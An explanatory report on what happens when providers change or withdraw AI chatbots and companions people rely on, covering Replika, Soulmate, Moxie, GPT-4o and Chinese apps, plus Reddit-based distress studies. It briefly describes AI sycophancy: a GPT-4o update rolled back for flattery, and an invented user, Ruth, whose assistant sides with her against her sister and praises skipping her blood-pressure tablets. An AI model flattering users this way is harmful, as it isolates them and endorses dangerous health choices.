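# Changing an AI system's behaviour when users already depend on it

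## What does it mean to depend on an AI system, and how can its behaviour be changed?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Replika runs on a company's computers, and people reach it through an app or a website. The company, called the provider, can change the chatbot at any time and for everyone at once. Most changes draw only a few complaints. But some people now turn to chatbots for company, for comfort on bad nights, or for parts of their job that they no longer do unaided. For them, a new tone or a missing feature can upset a daily routine or end what felt like a relationship. The provider often has a good reason for the change. The old behaviour may have been dangerous, sometimes to the users who valued it most. A safety update is a change that a provider makes mainly to stop its system from harming users or other people, though the update itself can also hurt people.

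### What a provider can change

A chatbot is built around a language model, an enormous set of numbers that a computer uses to work out a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The provider sets these numbers by training on text. Users reach the model only through the provider's software, which puts standing instructions (the "system prompt") before each message, covering matters like tone and topics to avoid. The software may also add notes from earlier conversations and run the text through a filter. The model then produces a reply, which another filter may check. The provider can change each of these parts separately.

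The most fundamental way to change an AI system's behaviour is to retrain the model. The provider trains it on further examples of the conduct it wants, which adjusts the numbers inside the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its log of changes to ChatGPT, record that in October 2025 the company trained a model called GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of emotional distress, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. Retraining is powerful, but its effects are hard to control. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that it described as an improvement to memory and scientific problem-solving. Four days later it restored the earlier version because the replies had become too flattering.

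The provider can also replace the model outright. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT continues old conversations on a newer model. A user can reopen a conversation from last year and get a reply from a model that wrote none of the earlier replies.

Rewriting a system's standing instructions is quicker because it requires no training. In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote these instructions to make the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational.

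A provider can use filters and similar constraints to block a subject without changing the rest of the system. A filter is a second program, usually a smaller one, that scores text for forbidden content and blocks what fails. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. The service restricted romantic and mature conversation for teenagers, who could still talk to the characters about other things. A provider can also use routing, in which software judges each message and picks which model will answer it. ChatGPT has used routing to send passages that show acute distress to models that OpenAI thinks handle them better. Some users had picked their model for how it responded in such moments, and they complained that the switch interrupted the conversation.

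Other changes limit how much of the system people can use without altering the model's manner. Chai, another companion app, experimented with showing users only the last 14 days of their chat history. Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of conversation a day and later ended open-ended chat for them altogether. A provider can also remove a single feature, as Replika did with erotic role-play in 2023. In May 2026, OpenAI dropped canvas, a separate window for editing documents and code, from its GPT-5.5 models. A provider can also close the service entirely, as happened when Embodied, the company behind the companion robot Moxie, shut down after a funding round collapsed.

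Do and colleagues call a change to an AI system a disruption when it alters or ends a relationship that users already have with the AI. They collected 30 disruptions from 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven withdrew a service, a character or a model. Seven reduced the amount of interaction or stored history, five narrowed what users could talk about, and four changed the model underneath a companion that stayed available. Two removed one way of reaching the companion, such as an iPhone app, and one removed a feature. Except where users lost access completely, the researchers included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, so the list is a poor guide to how often updates in general cause trouble. Safety or legal compliance was a factor in 15 of the 30. The other 15 were made for reasons unrelated to protecting anyone: money, company reorganisation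 or ordinary product development.

### Why users cannot keep the old version

Users of a hosted chatbot cannot keep an old version the way someone can keep using an old word processor on an old laptop for twenty years. The model runs on the provider's servers, and the app on a user's phone only sends text and displays replies. Once the provider switches those servers to a new version, the old one is gone for every user.

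There are ways around this, though none suits an ordinary user very well. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available through its API, the connection that software developers use to build their own products. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, enterprise and university customers whose workflows rely on an older model can keep using it for a limited period. Users have more control over an open-weight model, one whose numbers the maker publishes for anyone to download, such as the two OpenAI released in August 2025. A person with the hardware and patience to run such a model on their own machine can keep it exactly as it is.

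Models are also replaced quickly, so a user who settles on one can expect to have it for about half a year. Дорошенко, in *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site, dates the launch of GPT-5.5 to April 23, 2026 and its withdrawal from ChatGPT to October 14, with about four weeks' warning. Its successor, GPT-5.6, began to reach ChatGPT users on July 9, according to OpenAI. By November 24 it also had a retirement date, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, was reporting on users who called the news painful.

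Some changes are accidental. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time one of its models spent working on a problem before answering. It meant to do this for two settings but also did it for a third, the slow, careful one. People who had chosen that setting got less working time than they had chosen until OpenAI restored it on February 4.

### Liking, depending and being addicted

A user depends on an AI system if losing it, or losing one of its behaviours, would distress them or leave them unable to do something they now do with it. Someone who enjoys a chatbot every day but wouldn't mind losing it does not depend on it.

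Emotional dependence is reliance on the system for company, comfort or romance. Psychologists already measure it by asking people whether they would feel distress if they could no longer interact with their AI, as in the questionnaire on emotional bonds developed in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding (2026)*. The system need not be sold for this purpose. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count any system that provides companionship as an AI companion, whatever its designer intended. By this definition, ChatGPT is a companion for someone who returns to it every evening as to a friend, even if others use it only as office software.

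Practical dependence means relying on an AI system to get things done. A disabled person may use a voice assistant for tasks that would otherwise need a helper; Knox and colleagues mention people with limited mobility and people with multiple sclerosis. An office may have built its procedures around how one model formats a report. A user's skill may also have faded from lack of practice. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans about dependence on chatbots. The participants were aged 18 to 25 and used chatbots at least weekly. One programmer had moved from writing code to reviewing it and noticed their ability to write it declining. Another participant could not start a project without first brainstorming with AI.

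Of those 290 people, 74 described themselves as dependent. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship, and on average the group disagreed with the items on existing scales of AI dependence. When asked whether they could not bear to lose access, they typically chose the lowest rating. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss what young adults mean by dependence, which is using AI frequently and habitually and handing over thinking, learning and decisions to it. That seems right, since a questionnaire about emotional need would not identify a programmer who is out of practice. But it is also possible that some of the 74 only had a heavy habit and would manage well without chatbots after an annoying week.

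The two kinds of dependence often occur in the same person, and even with the same model. OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back after removing it because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative ideation elsewhere and also preferred the model's conversational style.

Addiction is a stronger claim than dependence, since people depend on hearing aids without being addicted to them. The nearest recognised condition is gaming disorder. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, the ICD-11, defines it by impaired control over gaming, giving gaming increasing priority over the rest of life, and continuing despite bad consequences, typically over twelve months. The ICD-11 has no equivalent for chatbot use. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) reviewed the research on "ChatGPT addiction" and found no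 robust evidence of the impaired control, distress and damage to daily functioning that the label requires. It noted that researchers had still built at least four scales to measure it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorder.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, disagree. They analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use, in which people described relapses and conflict with the rest of their lives. Some were absorbed in role-play, others in a relationship with a chatbot, and others in endless chains of questions. These accounts are good evidence that some people suffer in this way. They can't show how many do, because the researchers looked for posts about addiction and, as they acknowledge, the field has no agreed definition of it. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) concluded that it is far too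 early for a formal diagnosis but not too early for clinicians to ask patients about chatbots, which still seems sensible.

Dependence on an AI system does not always need to be cured. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who studies people's bonds with AI, told Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, that "Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. But he warned that attached users become vulnerable to whatever the company does next.

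### How many people this concerns

The share of people who use chatbots depends heavily on the purpose asked about. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, based on a February 2026 survey, found that 10% of US adults had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among employed adults, 38% used them for tasks at work. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports much higher use for emotional support among young adults.

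*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts the share of "AI companion users" much higher, at 27% of American adults who use the internet. It counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. When asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of these users said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up between 6 and 7% of adult internet users, which is probably the closest available figure for emotional dependence in the United States. However, respondents were guessing how they would feel, and people can miss something a lot without being distressed.

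*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who had used it as a companion were lonelier than the others, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonelier.

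Clinicians report both benefits and harms among patients who use chatbots. epocrates, a medical news and reference service, reported on an April 2026 survey of US psychologists. Among those with patients who used chatbots socially or for their mental health, 68% said these patients felt supported or validated, 36% reported patients becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions.

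### One user, one update

Ruth is an invented but plausible user. She is 61, widowed, and works part-time in a warehouse office. Since a small stroke she finds writing slow, so she dictates her emails and a chatbot tidies them up. In the evenings she talks to the chatbot, which replies warmly and takes her side. She sleeps better than she did a year ago.

The assistant takes Ruth's side on everything, though. When she complains about her sister, it agrees that the sister is controlling, and Ruth has stopped ringing her. When she writes that her blood-pressure tablets make her tired and that she may skip them, it praises her for listening to her body. The provider finds thousands of conversations like this and releases a retrained model that agrees less readily and encourages lonely users to turn to the people in their lives. Real providers have adopted similar aims. In October 2025, OpenAI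 added a section to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

That evening Ruth brings up her tablets again, and the assistant clearly warns her to speak to her doctor before she stops taking them. This may well prevent a second stroke. Then she writes that she misses her husband, and it replies with three tidy paragraphs and a helpline number. She feels dismissed. On Wednesday the emails it drafts for her are stiff, and she spends an hour fixing one. She can't return to Monday's version of the assistant, even just for the emails.

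The system's tendency to agree with Ruth had comforted her about her husband, but it also put her in danger over the tablets. A more careful update might have kept the warmth and removed the flattery. But both came from the same training, and if a provider waits until it can separate them cleanly, Ruth and users like her will keep getting bad advice.

Doctors have long faced a similar problem with drugs such as sleeping pills. Deprescribing is the planned and supervised reduction or stopping of a drug whose harms may now outweigh its benefits, and tapering means lowering the dose in steps. Deprescribing could be a model for AI because in both cases a person relies on something that helps and harms them, someone else controls the supply, and stopping abruptly can itself cause harm.

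## What happened when companies changed systems that people relied on?

Between 2023 and 2026, the companies behind Replika, Soulmate, the Moxie robot, ChatGPT and several Chinese chatbots each withdrew something users relied on. Most at first gave a week's warning or less.

### Replika, February to March 2023

Replika is a companion app from the San Francisco company Luka. In early 2023, paying subscribers could choose whether the chatbot was their friend, mentor, sibling, partner or spouse. About half of its users were in a romantic relationship with it. Subscribers could also use erotic role-play, flirting and exchanging sexual messages with the chatbot. A subscription cost about $70 a year or about $300 for life, so some people had paid for a companion they expected to keep for good.

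On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content through the app. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that used to return subscribers' advances now answered "let's change the subject".

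Replika had a reason to remove the feature for adults as well as children. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* review, the app was officially for adults only, but the Italian regulators found that it had no way to verify age. Without knowing which users were children, the company couldn't remove the feature for them alone. That does not explain why adults outside Italy lost it too.

Subscribers did not expect the change, and they did not know why it had happened or how long it would last. On Reddit and Discord they wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and some said they were in crisis. The moderators of the Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues describe no other help in those first weeks, from Luka or anyone else.

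On March 24, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let everyone who had signed up before February 1 go back to their original companion, including erotic role-play. Later users did not get that option. Kahn (2023) reported in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* that by July the company had launched a separate app, Blush, for users who wanted a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. Replika then had about 2 million active users, 500,000 of them paying.

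This compromise was sensible in one respect, because it restored the feature for existing users, who had a relationship to lose, and withheld it from newcomers. But the cut-off date did not take age into account. A fifteen-year-old who had joined in January met the cut-off, and only the new age checks could prevent them from using the feature.

### Soulmate, September 2023

Soulmate's users got nothing back when the app closed. In late September 2023, they learned that they had about a week left with their AI companions. Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that the company behind the app had a new owner and that the reasons for the closure appeared to be commercial. Users posted memorials to their companions on Reddit.

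In the days before and after the shutdown, Jaime Banks, who studies people's relationships with machines at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions about the loss, what they had decided to do and how they were coping. Most described something like a death, some metaphorically and others literally, while a few were only disappointed. According to Syracuse University, some said they had lost a close friend or the love of their life.

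The week's warning was short, but people used it. Many talked with the companion to work out what to do about the ending. Banks found that most coped by saving the companion's persona so that they could re-create it on another platform. They also supported one another in online forums. None of this would have been possible if the app had shut down without warning, which is a reason to give even very short notice.

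Thousands of people had used Soulmate, and the 58 who answered detailed questions about losing it were probably among those who minded most. Their answers are good evidence of what the loss could be like, but poor evidence of how many users felt that way.

### Moxie, December 2024 to January 2025

Moxie was a small blue robot with an animated face. It told jokes, played games and talked with children aged 5 to 10. Its maker, Embodied, sold it for $799. Its conversation came from a language model running on servers that Embodied rented, so the robot could do almost nothing without the company.

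In early December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing, after an investor who was to lead its next funding round pulled out at the last minute. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied told owners that their Moxie robots would probably stop working within days, that no staff would remain to answer questions and that it could not afford refunds. If it sold its assets, it would try to repay people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days. Families still paying in instalments would have to take that up with the lender. Embodied added that its terms of service let it stop at any time without notice, and that it was giving this warning as a courtesy.

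Parents could use a letter written for the children to explain what was happening. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) noted that some parents' videos of breaking the news had spread widely on TikTok. Longreads (2026), quoting Sara Harrison's reporting for MIT Technology Review, includes one parent's post: "Hope Embodied gives us a couple days to say goodbye." Another parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated.

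Some owners said goodbye to the robot. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* transcribes one exchange, in which a woman named Heather asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after Embodied turned it off. Moxie said that would be nice, then asked whether she had a special memory to share before they parted. The language model's unscripted replies were rather good, but the company had not planned a farewell for anyone.

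*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's public statements and users' reactions online, and its main criticism is that missing farewell. It argues that makers of social robots put great care into the first meetings and far less into the last ones. Moxie came with a series of "missions" through which child and robot got to know each other, but nothing comparable existed for the end. Parents therefore had to break the news, comfort the child and, if they wanted to save the robot, do the technical work themselves.

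Saving the Moxie robot looked impossible at first, because Embodied had told owners that nobody could reproduce its cloud services on a home computer. Some parents offered to pay far higher subscription fees, some wanted Embodied to publish its software, and a few reportedly suggested buying the company. Then its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, announced that former members of the technical team were building OpenMoxie, a program that would do part of the servers' work on an owner's own computer. According to Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots*, the plan was meant for owners "or technically inclined individuals".

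The program, OpenMoxie, did come out. Owners had to install a final update on the robot and then set up OpenMoxie at home before the servers shut down, on January 30, 2025 at the latest. In its announcement letter, *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied asked owners to follow every step carefully because it had no customer support, and sent anyone with questions to a Reddit thread and a TikTok video. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of who should be responsible when a child loses a robot, observes that the setup demanded significant programming skill. Families with a programmer could keep the robot working, but others had to find someone to help or give it up.

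Embodied had warned of a shutdown within days, but the servers had up to seven more weeks. The company had no money, and the law didn't require it to do any of this.

Moxie later came back under another owner, Moxie Robots, which was founded in 2025 according to its *About Us* page. The new company bought the rights and now reactivates old robots for a subscription of $39 a month. It received none of the earlier data, and it warns parents that the robot will not remember their child or anything they talked about. Embodied had promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, which is what most people would want for recordings of small children, but it also means that a child who gets Moxie back has to start over with it.

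### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

Unlike Embodied, OpenAI was not going out of business when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*) when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. As each consumer account received GPT-5, it lost GPT-4o and the other older models, and old conversations opened in the new model. "There's no deprecation period at all," wrote the software developer Simon Willison (2025), meaning that users had no time in which they could still choose the old version. During the launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. One customer, who posted a *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* on OpenAI's forum, said that customer support had promised in writing in June that OpenAI would not remove any existing models.

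Users protested immediately, and OpenAI quickly reversed its decision. On August 8 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that the company would watch how many did so before deciding how long to keep it. The same post, which Willison reproduced, said that the software that chose a model for each message had broken the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the first day's anger was probably about that fault and would have passed even if GPT-4o had not returned.

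By August 12, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o to the menu for all paying customers, whose plans started at $20 a month. People on free accounts stayed with GPT-5. Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed GPT-4o again.

Even paying users did not fully get the old arrangement back. From September, ChatGPT could switch an emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by leading to less unhealthy emotional reliance, so the company was trying to reduce something close to what these users wanted to keep. In November, a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned (badly matched to what its makers intend) and added, "I hope it dies soon."

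OpenAI announced the second removal on January 29, 2026, saying that GPT-4o and several other models would leave ChatGPT on February 13. The 15 days' notice was about twice what Soulmate's users had, but it still seems short. OpenAI explained that it had built the warmth and creative abilities that people missed into newer models, with settings for tone and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It said it wanted to concentrate on the models that most people used. It did not present the retirement as a safety update.

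If the 0.1% figure refers to all ChatGPT users, it includes everyone on a free account, who could not have chosen GPT-4o, so the share among people who had the choice must have been higher. Even a share this small can be many people, since 0.1% of every hundred million users is 100,000. This doesn't mean OpenAI was wrong to stop running a model that so few of its users wanted.

Businesses got more time than individuals. OpenAI let its business, enterprise and education customers keep GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job. Developers kept access to GPT-4o through the API, as the company had promised, but Wu found that on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that had been updated along with the model in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024, so anyone who turned to the API for GPT-4o got an older model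 than the one they had been talking to.

Users who objected posted under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with that tag on X, dated from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by theme, reason and demand. The posters wanted the model back, but they also complained about how its behaviour had changed while it was still available and about how OpenAI had made its decisions. Many doubted that the newer models were an adequate replacement. Because Wu searched for a protest slogan, the posts don't cover users who moved to GPT-5 without much trouble, and OpenAI's figures suggest that most did.

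OpenAI has since given more notice before retiring some models. On May 28, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3 in 90. Since o3, a model built for reasoning, got the longer notice, OpenAI does not seem to have based the notice periods on how attached users were.

### China, July 2026

In April 2026, five Chinese government departments issued rules against AI services that induce emotional dependence, effective July 15. On that day, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the companion features of their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Tencent, which owns WeChat, also shut down a companion service.

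These features had let people invent a character, give it a history, a personality and a voice, and talk to it for as long as they liked. Some based their characters on celebrities, game characters, former partners or dead relatives. Doubao had more than 8 million characters in May 2024, when 26 million people a month used the app. By June 2026 the app had 382 million monthly users, but no newer count of characters is public.

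Alibaba closed Qwen's characters immediately. ByteDance gave Doubao's users until October 15 to move theirs to Maoxiang, a sister app devoted to AI characters, and said it would then delete whatever remained. This was the longest transition any of these providers initially offered. But the two apps run on separate servers, and users suspected that their characters would not be the same after the move.

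Li Linlin, 24, told the Associated Press that she cried for days because she never got to say goodbye to her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years (ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, 2026). She felt as if their parents had forced them apart. Sixth Tone interviewed a 24-year-old postgraduate surnamed Li, quite possibly the same woman, who used to talk for more than five hours a day to Scaramouche, a character from the game Genshin Impact. She credited him with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She understood the business and regulatory reasons for the closure but objected to its bluntness, which she felt disregarded what users had put into these relationships.

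The case of another Doubao user, surnamed Chen, is less clear-cut. She had modelled her character on an ex-boyfriend she could no longer talk to, using recordings of his voice, and they had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. Sixth Tone reported that this had become an addiction that kept her clinging to the past, and that she had begun to value the attentive copy above her memories of the man. Chen seems like someone the regulators wanted to protect, but she did not move on when the feature closed. She joined a group campaigning for users' rights, transferred her data to Maoxiang and paid to recreate the ex-boyfriend on another platform. It never felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay to have the original character back.

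Others uninstalled the apps in protest or urged people to telephone the authorities. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that some people suspected the government really wanted women to stop talking to chatbots and have children. That is speculation, but it shows that a safety reason does little to console people who don't believe it. These accounts also come from a handful of people whom reporters sought out because they were upset, so they leave out users who stopped using the apps without much distress.

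### What differed between the cases

The companies under the least pressure did not give the most warning. OpenAI faced no outside deadline for its August 2025 change and gave users no notice. Embodied had run out of money but kept its robots running for several more weeks. Alibaba closed Qwen's characters on the day the Chinese rules took effect, although the rules had been public for about three months. ByteDance, under the same rules, allowed three more months.

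The reason for a change didn't determine how users reacted, either. Luka and the Chinese companies acted after regulators raised concerns about harm, while Soulmate and Moxie closed for financial reasons. People in all four cases described grief or heartbreak in much the same words. A provider therefore can't tell from the strength of a protest whether the change was a mistake.

The providers also differed in what they could undo. Luka and OpenAI still had the old version and a working business, and they reversed their changes, Luka after several weeks and OpenAI after a day. Embodied could only leave its customers to restore the service themselves. ByteDance could move its characters to another app, but new rules kept it from simply restoring the old feature.

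Some people got the old version back or kept it for longer. At Replika this depended on when they had joined, at OpenAI on whether they or their employer paid, and for Moxie on whether someone in the house could set up a server. None of these conditions identified the people who relied on the system most. For example, someone who talked to GPT-4o every evening on a free account lost it when GPT-5 launched, and the reversal OpenAI announced a day later did not restore their access.

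## How much harm does an abrupt change do, and why is it felt as a loss?

The people who mourned Replika, Soulmate or GPT-4o were describing real distress, but their accounts can't show how common it was or how long it lasted. Researchers have therefore compared what users posted on Reddit before and after a change. Signs of distress in these posts rise modestly on average when a provider disrupts a companion, but the rise seems to be much larger when the change takes away something the relationship depended on.

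### What 7.1 million posts and comments show

Do and colleagues studied 19 of the 30 disruptions they had catalogued, choosing those with a clear start date and a busy enough Reddit community. For each one, they collected the posts and comments written in the platform's forums from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, about 7.1 million in all. They used software to check each post and comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thinking. To measure grief, they used a list of words common in forums for bereaved people, and scored how emotionally charged and how pleasant those words were.

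Simply comparing the average before with the average after would be misleading, because a forum's mood may already have been getting worse. The researchers therefore used a method called an interrupted time series. They estimated the usual level and trend of, say, anxious posts over the 90 days, then extended that line past the day of the change to see what would probably have happened without it. They also tracked three forums that the change did not affect, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, so that a bad week for everyone wouldn't count against the chatbot. In simplified form, the model is:

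log-odds of an anxious post = usual level + usual trend + influence of the other forums + jump + (change in slope × days since the change)

The last two terms apply only after the change. The jump is how much distress rose immediately, and the change in slope is how quickly it then grew or faded.

After an average disruption, the odds of a post showing anxiety rose immediately by 10.1%, suicidal expression by 11.5% and stress by 5.8%. The odds are the number of posts showing a given sign of distress divided by the number without it. If 20 in every 1,000 posts had sounded anxious beforehand, a 10.1% rise in the odds would bring that to about 22. Someone reading the forum would probably not notice the change, but even one more suicidal post in a thousand matters if the person who wrote it is in danger.

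To explain why disruptions differed so much, Do and colleagues rated each event, yes or no, on four risk factors that a provider could assess in advance. One was relational discontinuity, meaning that the change removed or heavily restricted something through which users kept up the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. The others were whether the change affected especially vulnerable people, such as children; whether the provider had failed to explain the change properly beforehand; and whether the provider had offered no practical help with the transition.

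Relational discontinuity made the most consistent difference. Missing practical help also went with a larger immediate rise in loneliness.

| Comparison by Do and colleagues | Sign of distress | Difference in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disruption, against the earlier trend | Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| | Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| | Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
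| Relational discontinuity, against none | Suicidal expression | +45.6% | +10.2% to +90.9% |
| | Loneliness | +35.2% | +2.7% to +77.4% |
| | Stress | +12.3% | −1.3% to +28.0% |
| | Depression | +9.7% | −0.6% to +20.5% |
| No transition support, against some | Loneliness | +49.2% | +7.2% to +108.0% |
| | Depression | +7.7% | −3.2% to +19.2% |

Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies within each interval. Where an interval extends below zero, the data are consistent with no rise, or even a slight fall. Do and colleagues kept these results because they used a different test, designed to ensure that no more than about 5% of the reported effects point in the wrong direction. That choice is defensible, but it means the rise in suicidal expression after an average disruption is probable rather than certain.

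The 45.6% figure compares two kinds of disruption. It does not mean that suicidal expression rose by 45.6% whenever a provider broke up a relationship. In the full list of 30 events, 22 involved relational discontinuity. If the 19 events had the same mix, then under the model the odds of suicidal expression would have risen by about 23% after relational discontinuity and fallen by about 15% after the other events. Part of the gap would therefore come from forums where suicidal expression fell after a minor change.

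Some of the distress faded quickly. The extra loneliness associated with a lack of transition support shrank by 3.8% a day, a rate at which it would disappear in about ten days. Anxiety also fell faster after changes that involved relational discontinuity. The researchers detected no such decline in suicidal expression. They followed each forum for only two weeks and did not track individuals, so a forum could have become calmer because people recovered or because the unhappiest ones left.

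Poor notice had no detectable immediate effect, which is surprising given how much Soulmate's users did with their week of notice. But the researchers counted that week as adequate communication, just as they would have counted six months, so their rating can't show whether longer notice is better. Only a third of the 30 events had adequate notice. Depression rose by an extra 1.4% a day after poorly communicated changes, although the interval for that estimate also includes zero. A provider would be unwise to treat these results as evidence that it can skip the warning. Similarly, the lack of a detected effect for vulnerable groups is little evidence about young children who lose a robot, because the data come from Reddit, where they don't post.

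Unexpectedly, when people wrote in the language of grief, their words were more pleasant after changes that involved relational discontinuity than after other changes. This may be chance, since the interval includes zero. People may also have been writing tributes to a beloved companion, which contain many pleasant words. De Freitas and colleagues found something similar in their earlier study of Replika. Their software counted more joyful posts after the app removed erotic role-play, but many of these were jokes, fond memories and declarations of loyalty.

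The averages probably overstate what a typical update does, because the list consists mostly of changes that were already known to have upset people.

### Replika and GPT-5

De Freitas led a later study in Nature Human Behaviour (2026), which compared Replika's removal of erotic role-play with OpenAI's launch of GPT-5. According to Boles, the researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika's forums and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT's.

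The two groups of users also reacted differently. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a working paper that summarises the findings, reports that Replika's change provoked more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion altogether. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner, someone they turned to for comfort and security, were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for the old version. This suggests that to predict the reaction, a provider needs to know what people were using the system for as well as what changed technically.

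A negative post may express anger rather than grief. In the earlier Replika study of 12,793 posts, the number mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, while the number mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Many people were angry that the company had taken away something they had paid for, and some of them were surely grieving as well.

The reaction seems to have been specific to the removal of erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues found no comparable rise in negative posts during the same weeks of the previous year, and the share of negative posts fell slightly after another Replika update in June 2023. After the removal, negativity stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month.

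Boles reports much higher figures for mental health from the later study. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". This doesn't mean that a fifth of Replika's users, or even of those who posted, had a mental health crisis.

### What posts cannot show

None of these figures measures clinical harm, and neither Reddit study counted diagnoses, emergency visits or deaths. People exaggerate online, and someone in serious danger may post nothing.

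Software can also greatly overcount cases of distress. De Freitas and colleagues read 100 Replika posts that appeared to concern serious problems such as depression, and found that only 34 explicitly mentioned a struggle with mental health. Of those 34, 32 blamed the changes to Replika.

The same problem may affect Do and colleagues' measure of suicidal expression. Their software was trained on posts from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, where people who mention death usually mean their own. In a forum for AI companions, "they killed her" may be about a chatbot. If the software classified such posts as suicidal, some of the apparent rise in suicidal expression was grief or anger.

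The people posting may also have changed. Posts on Replika's forums rose from about 93 a day to 374 after the company removed erotic role-play, so many of the later posts probably came from people who had written little or nothing before. Posts can show much more distress overall when unhappy users arrive to complain, even if most users feel the same as they did before the change.

Other research also suggests that abrupt changes harm users, but it does not settle how severely. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. It tentatively concluded that such a loss may have effects resembling those of a break-up, but noted that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder. A provider could reasonably expect an abrupt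 change to hurt some of its users badly, but could not reliably estimate how many from this research.

### Why a working chatbot can seem to be gone

After Replika changed in 2023, users could still open the app and talk to a companion, but some wrote that their companion was gone or had become someone else. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to identity discontinuity, the user's judgement that the changed system is no longer the same individual.

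Research into how we judge whether someone is still the same person has found that people give more weight to moral character and personality than to memories. This holds even for how people see loved ones with neurodegenerative diseases. Memory loss disrupts their sense of who the person is less than a change in how that person treats others. If people judge chatbots in the same way, saving the chat history won't be enough to make an updated assistant seem the same. The assistant used by Ruth, the invented widow from earlier, may still have her husband's name stored after the update, but when she talks about him, it now offers her a helpline instead of responding warmly as it used to.

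Users feel an abrupt change as a loss only if they have a relationship to lose. In their first study, De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit, who rated eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a family member and a favourite app. One question asked participants to show how close they felt by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Replika scored higher than a close friend on closeness, support and satisfaction, and only a close family member scored higher than Replika.

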